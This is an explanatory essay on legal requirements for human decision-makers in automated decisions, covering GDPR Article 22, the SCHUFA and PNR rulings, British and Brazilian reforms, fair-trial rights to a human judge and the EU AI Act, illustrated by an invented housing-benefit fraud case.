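# Legal requirements for human decision-makers in automated decisions, and the rationale of shared fallibility

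## What is a human-decision requirement, and what does shared fallibility mean?

A human-decision requirement is a legal rule that a human must make, confirm, or be available to review a decision about a person. These rules appear in data protection statutes, the law of courts and administrative law, and they matter more as agencies and companies use software to score and sort people. According to *The right to human decision*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay have all endorsed some version of the idea. Many of these endorsements are in non-binding ethics guidelines.

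Lawmakers and philosophers have offered several kinds of reasons for these rules. One kind rests on the idea that whoever judges a person should be fallible and exposed in the same way as that person. "Shared fallibility" is a convenient label for this idea, which no author has stated in a standard form.

In an invented case, Joan Pryce lives with her son and receives a means-tested housing benefit. The agency that pays it uses a system that compares claims with tax, bank and address records and gives each claim a fraud score. Her claim scores above the threshold because a database lists a second adult at her address, and the system stops her payment. The second adult is her brother, who lives elsewhere but collects his post there. Pryce has also done three weeks of cleaning work and reported the wages late. The agency passes her file to a prosecutor, who charges her with fraud. A criminal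 court must then decide whether she acted dishonestly and, if so, what sentence to impose.

Her case involves a machine's mistake and a real lapse of her own. It also involves two different decisions, one about what the agency owes her and one about whether she is guilty.

### Four rules about human involvement

If the law requires a human to decide, an official opens Pryce's file, looks at the score if they want to, weighs the bank statements and decides whether to stop her payments. The payments continue until the official decides. The strictest version of this requirement keeps machines out of the decision entirely. *The right to human decision* distinguishes that version from a right to opt out, which lets the person affected choose a human decision-maker instead of the system. An opt-out would help Pryce only if she knew about it before the system reached her claim.

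A weaker rule requires a human to confirm the system's output, as when an official approves a stop notice that the system drafted. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify human roles by their causal effect. They call a compulsory approval a "gate" because no output takes effect without it, however routine it has become. But an official who decides from scratch is also a gate, so the two rules differ only in whose reasoning determines the decision. Baum and Laux offer a useful test for this, though they designed it for a different part of their taxonomy. Their test is whether the person could have formed the same judgment by independent means. A judge who reads a reoffending score alongside the evidence could have, but a surgeon who sees the edges of a tumour only through a computer overlay could not. An official whose screen shows a red flag, a draft letter and an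 "approve" button is in a worse position than either, since she has nothing to form a judgment from.

Under a third kind of rule, the system may stop the payment by itself, but the agency must have a person re-examine the decision if Pryce asks. Baum and Laux call a human in this sort of position a "switch", because the process runs by default and the human can redirect it. Pryce has to find out that a system made the decision, ask for the review, and pay her rent in the meantime. Review on request doesn't fit neatly into Baum and Laux's distinction between corrections made before an output takes effect and later ones that change how the system will treat future cases. An appeal that restores Pryce's benefit after six weeks comes too late to prevent the stop, but it concerns only her claim.

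The last rule requires a human to supervise the system as a whole. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) defines the usual terms: a human "in the loop" approves each decision, a human "on the loop" monitors and steps in on exceptions, and a human "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. Reviewing aggregate performance works for large volumes of decisions, but it reveals harm to individuals late. Pryce's agency might find after a year that a third of its second-adult flags were wrong, and raise the threshold without anyone ever having looked at her claim.

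European law contains both approaches. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based solely on automated processing, while Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), call the two regulations fundamentally different but see a similar goal in them, that nobody should face an automated decision without the possibility of human intervention. Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared overseer under Article 14 may protect people better than an official who merely clicks "approve". That is plausible for preventing errors, but such an overseer is much less help to someone who thinks she is owed a person's attention to her own case.

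An agency can combine the rules. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends layering them according to the stakes and requiring individual approval only for decisions above a certain value or about vulnerable people. Pryce might qualify on either ground.

### Solely automated and AI-assisted decisions

A decision is solely automated when no human is involved in a way that could change its outcome. In an AI-assisted decision, a human decides after receiving a system's score, recommendation or draft. The overnight decision to stop Pryce's benefit is solely automated. The prosecutor who reads her fraud score before charging her makes an AI-assisted decision, and so does a judge who sees the score at sentencing.

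Article 22 of the GDPR, as quoted in Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Because of the word "solely", the rule may not apply if a human is involved somewhere in the process.

The United Kingdom has added a test of how much the human must do to its own version of the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). Under the new Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The test matters when, for example, an official has to approve every stop and approves all three hundred that arrive each day. Anyone applying it must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling. The provision took effect on 5 February 2026,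 according to Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has turned the phrase into a practical test. It looks for a person who can exercise real influence before the decision takes effect and who has the authority, discretion and competence to alter it. An earlier ICO text quotes a similar European standard, under which people who review decisions on request need "the appropriate authority and capability to change the decision". A human decision-maker also needs information and time, because an official with full authority but only ten seconds per file can alter very little.

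The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), draft guidance updated on 31 March, uses "automated decision-making" narrowly, to mean solely automated decisions with significant effects. The term excludes AI-assisted decisions, however much the software contributed.

Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision Making Guidance and Sets Expectations* reports that many employers described their recruitment software as decision support. The ICO's evidence suggested that there was often no meaningful human involvement and that the tools were in effect making the decisions.

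The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American advocacy group, has objected to the distinction itself, warning in comments on the ICO's guidance of a "massive loophole" for humans who act solely on a system's conclusion. The loophole is narrower than EPIC feared, because under the ICO's current test the official with three hundred files is a rubber stamp and her approvals count as solely automated decisions. Proof is still a problem, since Pryce cannot tell from her letter whether anybody opened the file. It would be harder to classify an official who opens each file and has full power to refuse, but still agrees with the system every time.

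### What fallibility can mean

In ordinary English, "fallible" means able to be wrong. The official may make an error of fact by believing that the brother lives with Pryce, or an error of law by misreading the rule on overnight guests. Software can make both kinds of error. The system in Pryce's case already has the facts wrong, and a programmer who misread the rule would build the same legal error into every claim.

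Shared fallibility must mean more than that both parties make mistakes, because the fraud system makes mistakes too. If making mistakes were enough, an engineer who reduced the system's error rate would make it less fit to judge people, and one who added random errors would make it fitter. People more often cite human error as a reason to automate decisions. The philosopher Christine Susienka notes in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) that some people wonder whether human fallibility gives us a responsibility to hand certain decisions to machines.

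Fallibility can also mean being capable of doing wrong. Pryce may have hidden her wages on purpose. The official who handles her claim could lie about it or act from spite, and the judge could take a bribe. An automated system can cause an injustice, but it may not be able to commit one, because committing a wrong seems to require the ability to understand and heed a reason against it. Susienka grants that many AI systems pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but she denies that they can take on moral responsibility. Arguments that rely on this sense of fallibility depend on that denial, or a claim close to it, being true.

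In a third sense, shared fallibility means that the judge and the person she judges are both exposed to harm and to judgment. Pryce can lose her home and, if the court convicts her, perhaps her liberty. The judge can also fall ill, lose her own savings and end up claiming the same benefit. A higher court can overturn her rulings, and another judge can try her if she cheats on her taxes. The agency can correct or retire its system, but on most views the system loses nothing as a result.

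A judge can be subject to legal judgment without being exposed to the harm her own decisions may cause. A rich judge with secure tenure, for example, is answerable to the criminal law but is unlikely ever to need housing benefit. For this reason, some defenders of shared fallibility rely on role-reversibility, the condition that judge and judged could have been in each other's place if contingent events had gone differently. This condition is easier to meet than equality of risk, but it is vaguer because it depends on which events count as contingent.

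Shared fallibility, then, is the idea that a decision-maker should be liable to error, wrongdoing or harm in the way the person judged is. It yields four separate claims:

- Judges should be open to judgment. Whoever convicts Pryce should live under the law that she applies to Pryce. The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson defend a version of this under the name of role-reversible judgment.
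- Only beings capable of wrongdoing can blame or show mercy. The claim bears on the criminal court far more than on the agency, which can stop a payment without blaming anyone. It concerns standing to blame, the entitlement to blame someone, which is distinct from whether the accusation is true.
- Respect needs a vulnerable decision-maker. Susienka argues that people are owed recognition respect, the respect due to someone simply as a person, and that in high-stakes decisions this requires a human who takes the decision on as her own. She thinks shared vulnerability helps to make such recognition possible.
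- Awareness of possible error improves judgment. An official who remembers her own past mistakes may telephone Pryce about the second adult before she stops the money.

### Intrinsic and instrumental reasons

These claims support human involvement in different ways. A reason is instrumental if it depends on the results a human produces, such as fewer wrongful stops, and intrinsic if human involvement would matter even when the results were identical without it.

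To tell these claims apart, suppose that a court and a machine would give Pryce the same sentence and would agree in every other case too. The claim about awareness of error then gives no reason to prefer the court, because such awareness was supposed to improve judgments and the judgments are the same. Susienka's claim still gives a reason, since she says the threat to dignity would remain even if human experts agreed that the AI's decisions were correct. So does the claim about blame, since its defenders can hold that a machine's sentence expresses no blame, whatever its length. Whether openness to judgment gives a reason depends on its purpose. It gives none if the purpose is to make judges careful, but it still does if the purpose is to ensure that nobody judges from above the law.

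The practical claim that humans catch machine errors is separate from these four. Huq retells a real example from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil. An Arkansas woman, Catherine Taylor, failed an automated background check and lost her chance of federal housing assistance, until "one conscientious human being" looked into the result and found that the system had flagged her in error. The story shows that a human can catch such a mistake, but not how often. The person who helped Taylor also did not need to share her fallibility. A second program that spotted the error would have helped her just as well, and a reviewer's tendency to make mistakes is a reason not to rely on that reviewer. Evidence that reviewers correct few errors would badly weaken the practical claim but would not affect the intrinsic ones.

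People's reasons for wanting human involvement affect which rule they will accept. Someone who cares only about results may accept close supervision of the system without individual review, and Huq ultimately favours a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". Someone who believes that Pryce is owed a person's judgment cannot accept that, because a supervisor who studies error rates never considers her case. A human signature on the stop notice may not be enough either. Susienka doubts that having a human endorse the output, with the power to override it, sufficiently protects the affected person's dignity, and she thinks such overrides would be rare. With review on request, somebody would at least look at Pryce's own file, but only after the payment had stopped and only if she asked.

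## How does data protection law limit decisions made by machines alone?

Data protection law governs what organisations may do with information about people. Its main rule requiring a human decision-maker is Article 22 of the GDPR, which forbids solely automated decisions with serious effects unless one of three exceptions applies. Even when an exception applies, the person can ask for a human to step in afterwards. Article 22 descends from a French statute of 1978.

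### From French law to a European directive

In early 1974 the French press and public reacted sharply to SAFARI, a plan to use a single identifier across all of the state's registers and files. The government appointed a commission to propose safeguards. The Commission Informatique et libertés (1975) found few violations of liberty through computing but expected the risks to grow as the files grew. It called in one heading for people to be able to dispute the "truths" (the commission's quotation marks) that computers produce.

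The law of 6 January 1978 followed. Its final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), restricts courts more than anyone else. Under Article 2, no court decision that assesses human behaviour may be based on automated processing that defines a person's profile or personality. Administrative and private decisions may not be based *solely* on such processing. On this wording, a judge could not base a sentence on a computerised personality profile even if other evidence supported the same conclusion, while a bank or benefits office could use a profile if it also had another ground for its decision. Article 3 gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them. Communist members of the Sénat had warned in their own bill that relying on computing alone could produce a stereotyped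 image of a person, contrary to what he really was.

The European Commission's first proposal for a data protection directive, in 1990, adopted the French rule for administrative and private decisions but left out the stricter one for courts. The Commission's reason at the time was that people have an interest in influencing decisions that matter to them, and they lose that influence if institutions judge them on their "data shadow" alone.

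Two years later, the European Commission shifted the emphasis to the human decision-maker. In its commentary on automated decisions in the *Amended proposal for a Council Directive on the protection of individuals* (1992), it warned that a machine's result has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight, "thus abdicating his own responsibilities". Its example was an employer who rejects a job-seeker solely because of a computerised psychological test. It was less troubled by a cash dispenser that refuses money to a customer who has exceeded his credit limit, because the dispenser draws up no personality profile. Under the proposal, lenders could approve loans by score alone, but after a bad score they had to protect the applicant's interests, for example by delaying a final answer until someone had made a "flesh-and-blood"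 study of the case.

The Commission feared that officials would defer to the machine's result. The commentary includes such decisions in the ban on solely automated decisions by describing the prohibited conduct as "the strict application by the user" of the system's results. The user is a person, so even in 1992 a decision could count as solely automated when a human was involved. Much of the later law concerns when such a decision counts as solely automated.

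None of these reasons appeals to shared fallibility. In the 1992 commentary, human fallibility is the hazard, because people tend to trust the machine too much. The Commission's language about a "flesh-and-blood" study comes closest, but the Commission offered such a study as one way to safeguard the applicant and made no claim about the examiner's own vulnerability. Recital 71, in the GDPR's explanatory preamble, addresses inaccurate data, errors and discriminatory effects. Defenders of shared fallibility may still think these rules serve their purpose, but they have to supply the argument themselves.

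Article 15 of Directive 95/46/EC, adopted in 1995, gave the rule its lasting form. People had the right not to be subject to decisions that had legal effects or significantly affected them and were based solely on automated processing intended to evaluate personal aspects such as creditworthiness or conduct. The article made exceptions for contracts and for decisions authorised by law, each with safeguards. Parliament had wanted a third exception for people who consented, but the European Commission refused because it considered consent a poor safeguard between unequal parties, such as an employer and a job-seeker. The GDPR later added an exception for explicit consent.

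The GDPR has applied directly since May 2018, without the national legislation that a directive needs to take effect. As Huq points out, it also carries heavy financial penalties.

### The elements of Article 22

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA case, the Court of Justice of the European Union set out three conditions for Article 22 to apply. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal effects on the person or affect her in a similarly significant way.

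The GDPR does not define "decision". The Court reads the word broadly, to cover much more than formal rulings, partly because recital 71 says a decision "may include a measure". The recital's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

"Solely" is harder to interpret, because people choose the data, the target and the threshold for every automated system. Huq concludes that claims to a human decision are really about when humans are involved, not whether they are. Article 22 fits that description, since its test is whether a human comes between the system's output and its effect on the person. Many legislatures have adopted the same approach. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies on human oversight from around the world and found that 20, all enacted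 or proposed legislation, restrict "solely" automated decisions.

A decision has legal effects if it changes someone's rights or legal status. The Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of EU data protection authorities, gave the denial of housing benefit as an example in its 2018 guidelines. Other decisions can be similarly significant without changing any right. For instance, nobody has a legal right to a loan, but an applicant who is refused one may lose a home.

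Article 22 gives people a "right not to be subject" to such decisions, which could mean merely that they may object. Huq wrote in 2020 that, on its face, it was an opt-out. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since held that it is a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if the person affected never invokes it. This matters a great deal to someone like Pryce, who learns of the system only after it has stopped her money.

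The prohibition has three exceptions. An organisation may take a solely automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the decision may use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, only if the person has explicitly consented to that use or a law that serves a substantial public interest allows it, and only with further safeguards.

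When an automated decision is based on a contract or consent, Article 22(3) gives a person at least the right to obtain human intervention from the controller (the organisation responsible for the processing), to express her point of view and to contest the decision. For decisions authorised by law, the article requires only "suitable measures", which a legislature might have read as allowing it to omit human intervention. In SCHUFA the Court relied on recital 71 to hold that suitable measures include at least the same three rights. Any EU country that authorises automated benefit decisions by statute must therefore provide for human intervention.

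Article 22 combines two of the rules about human involvement. A human must make the decision by default, and where an exception applies, the person affected gets human review on request.

People can't easily contest a decision without knowing how the system reached it. Recital 71 of the GDPR mentions a right to an explanation, but Article 22 does not. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided in February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union found such a right in Article 15, which covers access to one's data. The controller must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. If it claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must submit the information to the supervisory authority or court, which weighs the person's right of access against the protection of those secrets.

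### When the score is itself the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores to banks and other businesses. It uses the behaviour of people with similar characteristics to predict whether a person will repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to disclose the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but it refused to reveal the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it decided nothing, because its customers made the decisions on contracts.

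The data protection commissioner in Hesse rejected OQ's complaint. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the European court whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision. SCHUFA's position would have left a gap in the law. The bank could say that its staff had made the decision, or, if Article 22 did apply to the bank, that it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA did know, but could say that it had made no decision.

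The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a score is a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Wiesbaden court had found that banks refused consumer loans to people with low scores in almost all cases, so the score played "a determining role". Treating the score as only preparation for the bank's decision would make it easier for companies to circumvent Article 22. Producing such scores is therefore unlawful unless one of the article's exceptions applies.

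This is an ingenious answer to the problem of humans who defer to machines. The Court located the decision at an earlier stage, where no human was involved, so it did not have to ask what the bank's employee was thinking, or even whether there was one. As a result, however, OQ's right to human intervention is now a right against SCHUFA, whose staff can correct a false entry but cannot grant her a loan.

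The holding also depends on how lenders behave. As a commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, it was far from obvious that a SCHUFA score was a decision, and the Court relied on the Wiesbaden court's description to settle the point. A score that lenders often disregard would probably fall outside the ruling. It is also unclear how far the ruling extends to an organisation that both produces a score and acts on it. The Court's argument about circumvention concerned three parties, one of which had the knowledge while another took the final action, whereas a benefits agency that runs its own fraud system has the knowledge and takes the action itself. But the Court's broad definition of "decision" doesn't depend on the number of parties, and it would be odd if a company could escape the ruling by bringing its scoring in-house.

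### When is a human really involved?

Well before SCHUFA, European regulators in the Article 29 Working Party issued guidelines saying that human oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The person who carries it out must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. An organisation cannot escape Article 22 by inventing human involvement. If its staff routinely apply automated profiles without any real influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. The French Council of State had similarly said in a 2014 study, which a deputy cited in a written question to the Assemblée nationale, that human intervention should be real and not merely formal.

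These standards combine evidence of what reviewers could do with evidence of what they actually do. An organisation can document reviewers' authority, competence and access to the data in a job description and a manual, but only the record of their decisions shows whether they influence the result.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied the test in 2023, after Uber deactivated the accounts of several drivers for alleged fraud. Uber said that members of its risk team had reviewed the cases. A lower court had accepted this, but the appeal court treated the deactivations as solely automated because Uber had failed to show that the human contribution was much more than symbolic. It mattered that Uber had to produce the evidence. Under the GDPR's accountability principle, a controller must be able to demonstrate that it complies, which would also ease Pryce's problem of proof.

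An official may open every file but never disagree with the system. If only her powers count, she is meaningfully involved. The Court's reasoning in SCHUFA suggests looking at outcomes instead, because the Court was persuaded by the fact that bad scores nearly always led to refusals. But agreement is ambiguous evidence, since an official may agree with a good system because she has checked each file and found it right, or with a bad one because she has stopped checking. How she handles cases in which the system is known to be wrong, and how long she spends on each file, would be better evidence. Experiments on deference to automated advice have measured such things, but neither the guidelines nor the judgments require anyone to measure them.

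The uncertainty is likely to grow. *The right to human decision* argues that the line between human and AI decisions is already unclear in places, and that hybrid decision-makers will blur it further.

### Police work and passenger data

The Law Enforcement Directive, Directive (EU) 2016/680, was adopted alongside the GDPR and covers criminal investigations by the police and prosecutors, which the GDPR does not. Article 11 of the directive requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect her, unless EU or national law authorises them and provides safeguards, including at least a right to human intervention. The article has no exception for contracts or consent, which would make little sense between a suspect and the police. A charge against Pryce would fall under these rules, while the agency's decision on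 her benefit would ordinarily fall under the GDPR.

The most detailed ruling on human review in this field concerns air travel. Under the EU's Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive, airlines send booking data to national units, which automatically compare them with police databases and pre-determined criteria to find possible terrorists and serious criminals. The Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, challenged the Belgian law implementing the system. In June 2022, the Court of Justice upheld the directive but interpreted it narrowly (*Ligue des droits humains*, C-817/19).

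The PNR Directive already required a human to check every match individually. This check matters because, according to European Commission figures that the Court cited, at least five out of six people whom the automated comparison flagged in 2018 and 2019 turned out on individual review to be false matches. Under the judgment, national units must give their reviewers clear rules and objective criteria, and keep records of the review. If the reviewer and the system disagree, the authorities must prefer the reviewer's result.

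The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change their own criteria, or the weight of each criterion, without human intervention. It reasoned that if nobody can find out why a program flagged a passenger, the reviewer cannot assess the result and the passenger cannot effectively challenge it in court. This goes further than the test of authority and competence, because even a highly qualified officer with full power to clear a passenger cannot properly review a result if the system gives no reason for it.

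The five-in-six figure is a strong reason to check that particular system's output. Reviewers cleared many innocent people, although the figure does not measure how many wrong results they let stand. The judgment's reasons, like the Commission's in 1992, concern accuracy and the ability to contest a result, so an infallible reviewer would also have satisfied the Court.

### Pryce's benefit under the GDPR

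If Pryce lived in an EU country, the overnight stop to her housing benefit would meet all three conditions. Stopping a payment is a decision, no human reviewed the score before the payment stopped, and losing housing benefit is a legal effect. Under older versions of the rule, the agency might have been able to argue that a database match about her address was not a profile of her personality. That argument is unlikely to help under the GDPR, which covers automated processing "including profiling".

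The agency would then need an exception. It has no contract with Pryce, and a claimant who needs the money for rent cannot freely consent, so it would have to rely on a law that authorises automated stops. Such a law is possible, because recital 71 mentions the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as a purpose for which states may authorise automated decisions. (France's Constitutional Council added conditions for public authorities in 2018.) If no such law exists, the stop is unlawful whether or not the brother lives with her. If one exists, Pryce can demand human intervention, explain about her brother and contest the result.

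If an official approves the stop before it takes effect, the agency would say that Article 22 no longer applies. A regulator testing that claim would ask whether the official could refuse, whether she could see the tax and address records as well as the score, whether she understood what the score meant, and whether officials ever did refuse. The official with three hundred stops a day fails most of these tests. An official who phoned Pryce about the second adult would pass easily, and would probably have found the mistake.

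Pryce would find it harder to challenge the decisions of the prosecutor and the judge. Their decisions are AI-assisted, so data protection law's ban on solely automated decisions does not stop them from reading her fraud score. She could argue from SCHUFA that the score determined the charge, but she would need evidence that prosecutors nearly always follow it. In 1978, French legislators addressed this problem by omitting the word "sole" from the rule for courts. France still has a version of that rule, but Article 22 has no equivalent, and the EU AI Act regulates the use of such systems in court differently.

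### Retreats in Britain and Brazil, and a proposal in Brussels

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Solely automated decisions with significant effects were generally prohibited but are now generally allowed if the organisation has a lawful basis for processing the data and puts safeguards in place. It must tell people about the decision, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention if they request it. A similar prohibition to the old one still applies to decisions that use sensitive data.

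Under British law, the agency in Pryce's case would no longer need a specific exception for the automated stop unless the system drew on sensitive data, such as a record of her disability. She would have a right to be heard by a human, but only after the stop. The test of meaningful human involvement therefore matters less in Britain, where failing it usually means only that the organisation owes the safeguards, whereas under the GDPR it can make a decision unlawful. Article 22D also lets the Secretary of State make regulations about which kinds of case do or do not count as having meaningful human involvement.

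The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, proposed in November 2025, would make a more modest change. It would rewrite Article 22 as a list of when solely automated decisions are allowed, with the same three exceptions as now. The substantive change is to the exception for contracts. Regulators have tended to say that an automated decision isn't "necessary" for a contract if a less intrusive method would work, and having a human decide is often such a method. Under the proposal, an automated decision could be necessary even if a human could have made it. That would help online lenders considerably but would not affect benefit agencies, which have no contracts with claimants. The proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, and the existing Article 22 applies in the meantime.

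Brazil's General Data Protection Law of 2018 originally let people request review "by a natural person" of decisions based solely on automated processing. A presidential decree removed those words in December 2018, before the law took effect. In 2019, Congress tried to restore human review in a softer form, which would have let the data protection authority adjust the requirement to an organisation's size and the volume of its data. President Jair Bolsonaro vetoed that paragraph, and Congress did not override him. Bolsonaro said human review would make many companies' business models unworkable, especially those of start-ups, and would harm the supply of credit to consumers.

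Article 20 of the Brazilian law still gives people a right to have a decision reviewed and to learn the criteria behind it, subject to trade secrets. If a company withholds the criteria to protect trade secrets, the authority may audit the system for discrimination. But the law no longer specifies who must carry out the review, so a company can plausibly answer a complaint about one program by running another. If the second program is accurate, this may satisfy someone who wants only the right result. Someone in Pryce's position in Brazil, who wanted a person to hear about her brother's post, would have no right to a human reviewer under Article 20.

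## Must a judge be a human being?

Apart from the French rule of 1978 for courts, data protection law does little to limit the use of machines in court, because a judge may consult a score as long as she makes the decision herself. Whether the judge must be a human being depends on other law. A few recent instruments, such as an Italian statute of 2025, expressly reserve judicial decisions to people. The much older human rights treaties guarantee a hearing before a "tribunal", so lawyers can only infer a right to a human judge from that word and its context.

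Courts have had few chances to test the inference, because hardly any state lets a machine decide cases. The best-known example, an Estonian AI judge, never existed. *Wired* reported in 2019 that Estonia was designing one for claims of up to €7,000, and legal scholars repeated the story. *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019) opens with it, describing an algorithm that would read the parties' documents and reach a decision they could appeal to a human judge. In 2022 Estonia's Ministry of Justice denied that it was developing a robot judge, for small claims or anything else.

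In England, an algorithm makes the first decision on a minor court matter. In Online Civil Money Claims, a court procedure for recovering debts, a defendant can admit the debt and ask for time to pay. The algorithm then orders the instalments, and a dissatisfied party can ask a judge to reconsider (Meliniotis, 2026, *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*). The algorithm decides only how fast the admitted debt must be paid off.

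### What the fair-trial treaties imply

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights entitles people to a fair and public hearing by an independent and impartial tribunal established by law. Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, uses nearly the same words and adds that the tribunal must be competent. Neither article explicitly requires a tribunal to consist of human beings. Farooqui, in *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* (2026, Polish for "the right to be judged by a human"), argues that both do so implicitly. The European Convention dates from 1950, when non-human judges existed only in science fiction, so on this view its drafters assumed that a judge had to be human and saw no need to write it down.

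An assumption of that kind proves little. The drafters presumably also assumed that everyone at a hearing would be in the same room, yet courts now hear witnesses by video. Since they never considered machine judges, their silence doesn't show what they would have decided. The European Court of Human Rights reads the Convention as a "living instrument", whose meaning can change with conditions in Europe, but it could use that doctrine either to protect human judges or to accept automated ones if enough states adopted them. Defenders of the inferred right therefore need to show that a tribunal has to do something only a person can do.

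One possible reason to require a human judge is independence. Marcin Górski argued in a 2023 essay, which Farooqui summarises, that an AI system remains a tool of the people who design and control it and lacks a judge's conscience and autonomy. The worry about control is serious, because a ministry that could retrain the judge after an unwelcome ruling would have more power over the court than one that only appoints judges. But an independent body could control the system instead, and the law could forbid changes to it while a case was pending. Farooqui calls judicial independence extraordinarily difficult to secure for an AI system, which is a weaker claim than calling it impossible. The argument therefore excludes machines in principle only if independence means having a mind of one's own.

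The duty to hear the parties may also require a human judge. The European Court of Human Rights expects courts to consider the parties' arguments genuinely, and Farooqui doubts that a machine could do so. He also objects that an algorithmic judge could not explain its reasoning in accessible language. That objection is much weaker now that language models can write fluent reasons for almost any result. It is harder to know whether those reasons produced the result, but critics have long raised the same doubt about human judges.

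The court's case law may offer better support. In a 2020 case about an irregular judicial appointment in Iceland, it held that a tribunal must by its nature consist of judges chosen on merit, with both technical competence and moral integrity. A program might pass a test of competence, but it is hard to say what moral integrity would mean for a program. Still, the case concerned only human appointees, so the Strasbourg judges had no more reason than the drafters of 1950 to think about machines.

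Professional and international bodies have gone further than the courts. The Council of Bars and Law Societies of Europe called in 2021 for a guaranteed right to a human judge "at all stages of the proceedings". Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, wrote in a report to the General Assembly that the right to an independent and impartial tribunal "requires access to a human judge". Courts may find such statements persuasive but do not have to follow them.

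"Access" is the right word, because a machine might be allowed to decide first even if a tribunal has to be human. Under the Strasbourg court's case law, a body that falls short of Article 6 may decide many civil disputes if the parties can then go to a court with full power to re-examine the matter. England's instalment orders probably meet that condition. But the Strasbourg court has insisted that ordinary criminal courts comply with Article 6 at first instance. If the inference is sound, Pryce could demand a human judge at her fraud trial, while someone who owed £900 might get one only by asking after a machine had decided.

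Some scholars strengthen the inference by appealing to human dignity. In *AI in the Courtroom*, Lefley interprets Article 6 in light of dignity, which she takes to include protection against dehumanisation, and calls the result a "thicker" reading of the article. On that reading, an automated court threatens litigants because nobody hears them and they receive neither human judgment nor empathy. Lefley concludes that dignity "strongly suggests" a need to keep human judges at the core of the process. According to Farooqui, she states flatly in other work with Mimi Zou that Article 6 includes the right to a human judge.

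The appeal to dignity is useful because it would still apply if machines reasoned and explained themselves well. But dignity can also count in favour of automation. Lefley starts from the interest in using AI to increase courts' capacity, and Article 6 guarantees a hearing within a reasonable time. A tenant who waits three years for a judge to reach her case has not been heard either. The dignity argument is therefore strongest where the stakes are high and a human hearing is actually available, as at a criminal trial. It also depends on an account of why respect has to come from a person, which philosophers such as Susienka have tried to supply.

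### The EU AI Act

According to *Recital 61* of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, AI can support judges but should not replace them, and "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". However, a recital is not binding by itself, and no article of the Act repeats the sentence. Meliniotis writes that the Act stands firmly against replacing judges entirely. That fairly describes its purpose, but a litigant who wanted to stop an automated court would need another legal basis.

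The binding provisions regulate the tools that judges use. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI, which are lawful but subject to strict conditions. SpringLex, an online edition of EU law, reproduces point 8(a), which covers systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a concrete set of facts. Point 8(a) also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution.

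The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a guide to this part of the annex, uses examples to show which programs are high-risk. A program that drafts judgments is high-risk, as is one that drafts small-claims decisions from case data and templates, because its output is so close to the decision. Programs that transcribe hearings, assign cases to judges by workload, or search the evidence and build a chronology from it are not high-risk, but a transcription program that also picked out the key arguments could be.

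Article 6(3) of the Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) exempts some listed systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they perform a narrow procedural task or improve work that a human has already finished. The Commission applies this exemption to a program that compares a judge's draft with the case file and points out factual questions the draft has missed, as long as it does not suggest the answers. A program that writes the first draft for the judge to check is not exempt. This distinction is sensible because a judge who has already reached a view can compare the program's output with it.

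Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system that remains high-risk must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to accept a system's output with too little scrutiny) and disregard or reverse its output. An institution that uses such a system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and a court may well choose the judges who use the system. Banks (2026) concludes in *Judges-in-the-loop?* that the task is too big for those judges alone. A judge who sees only her own cases can reject a strange suggestion in one of them, but she cannot tell whether the system misreads the same kind of tenancy agreement in every court in the country.

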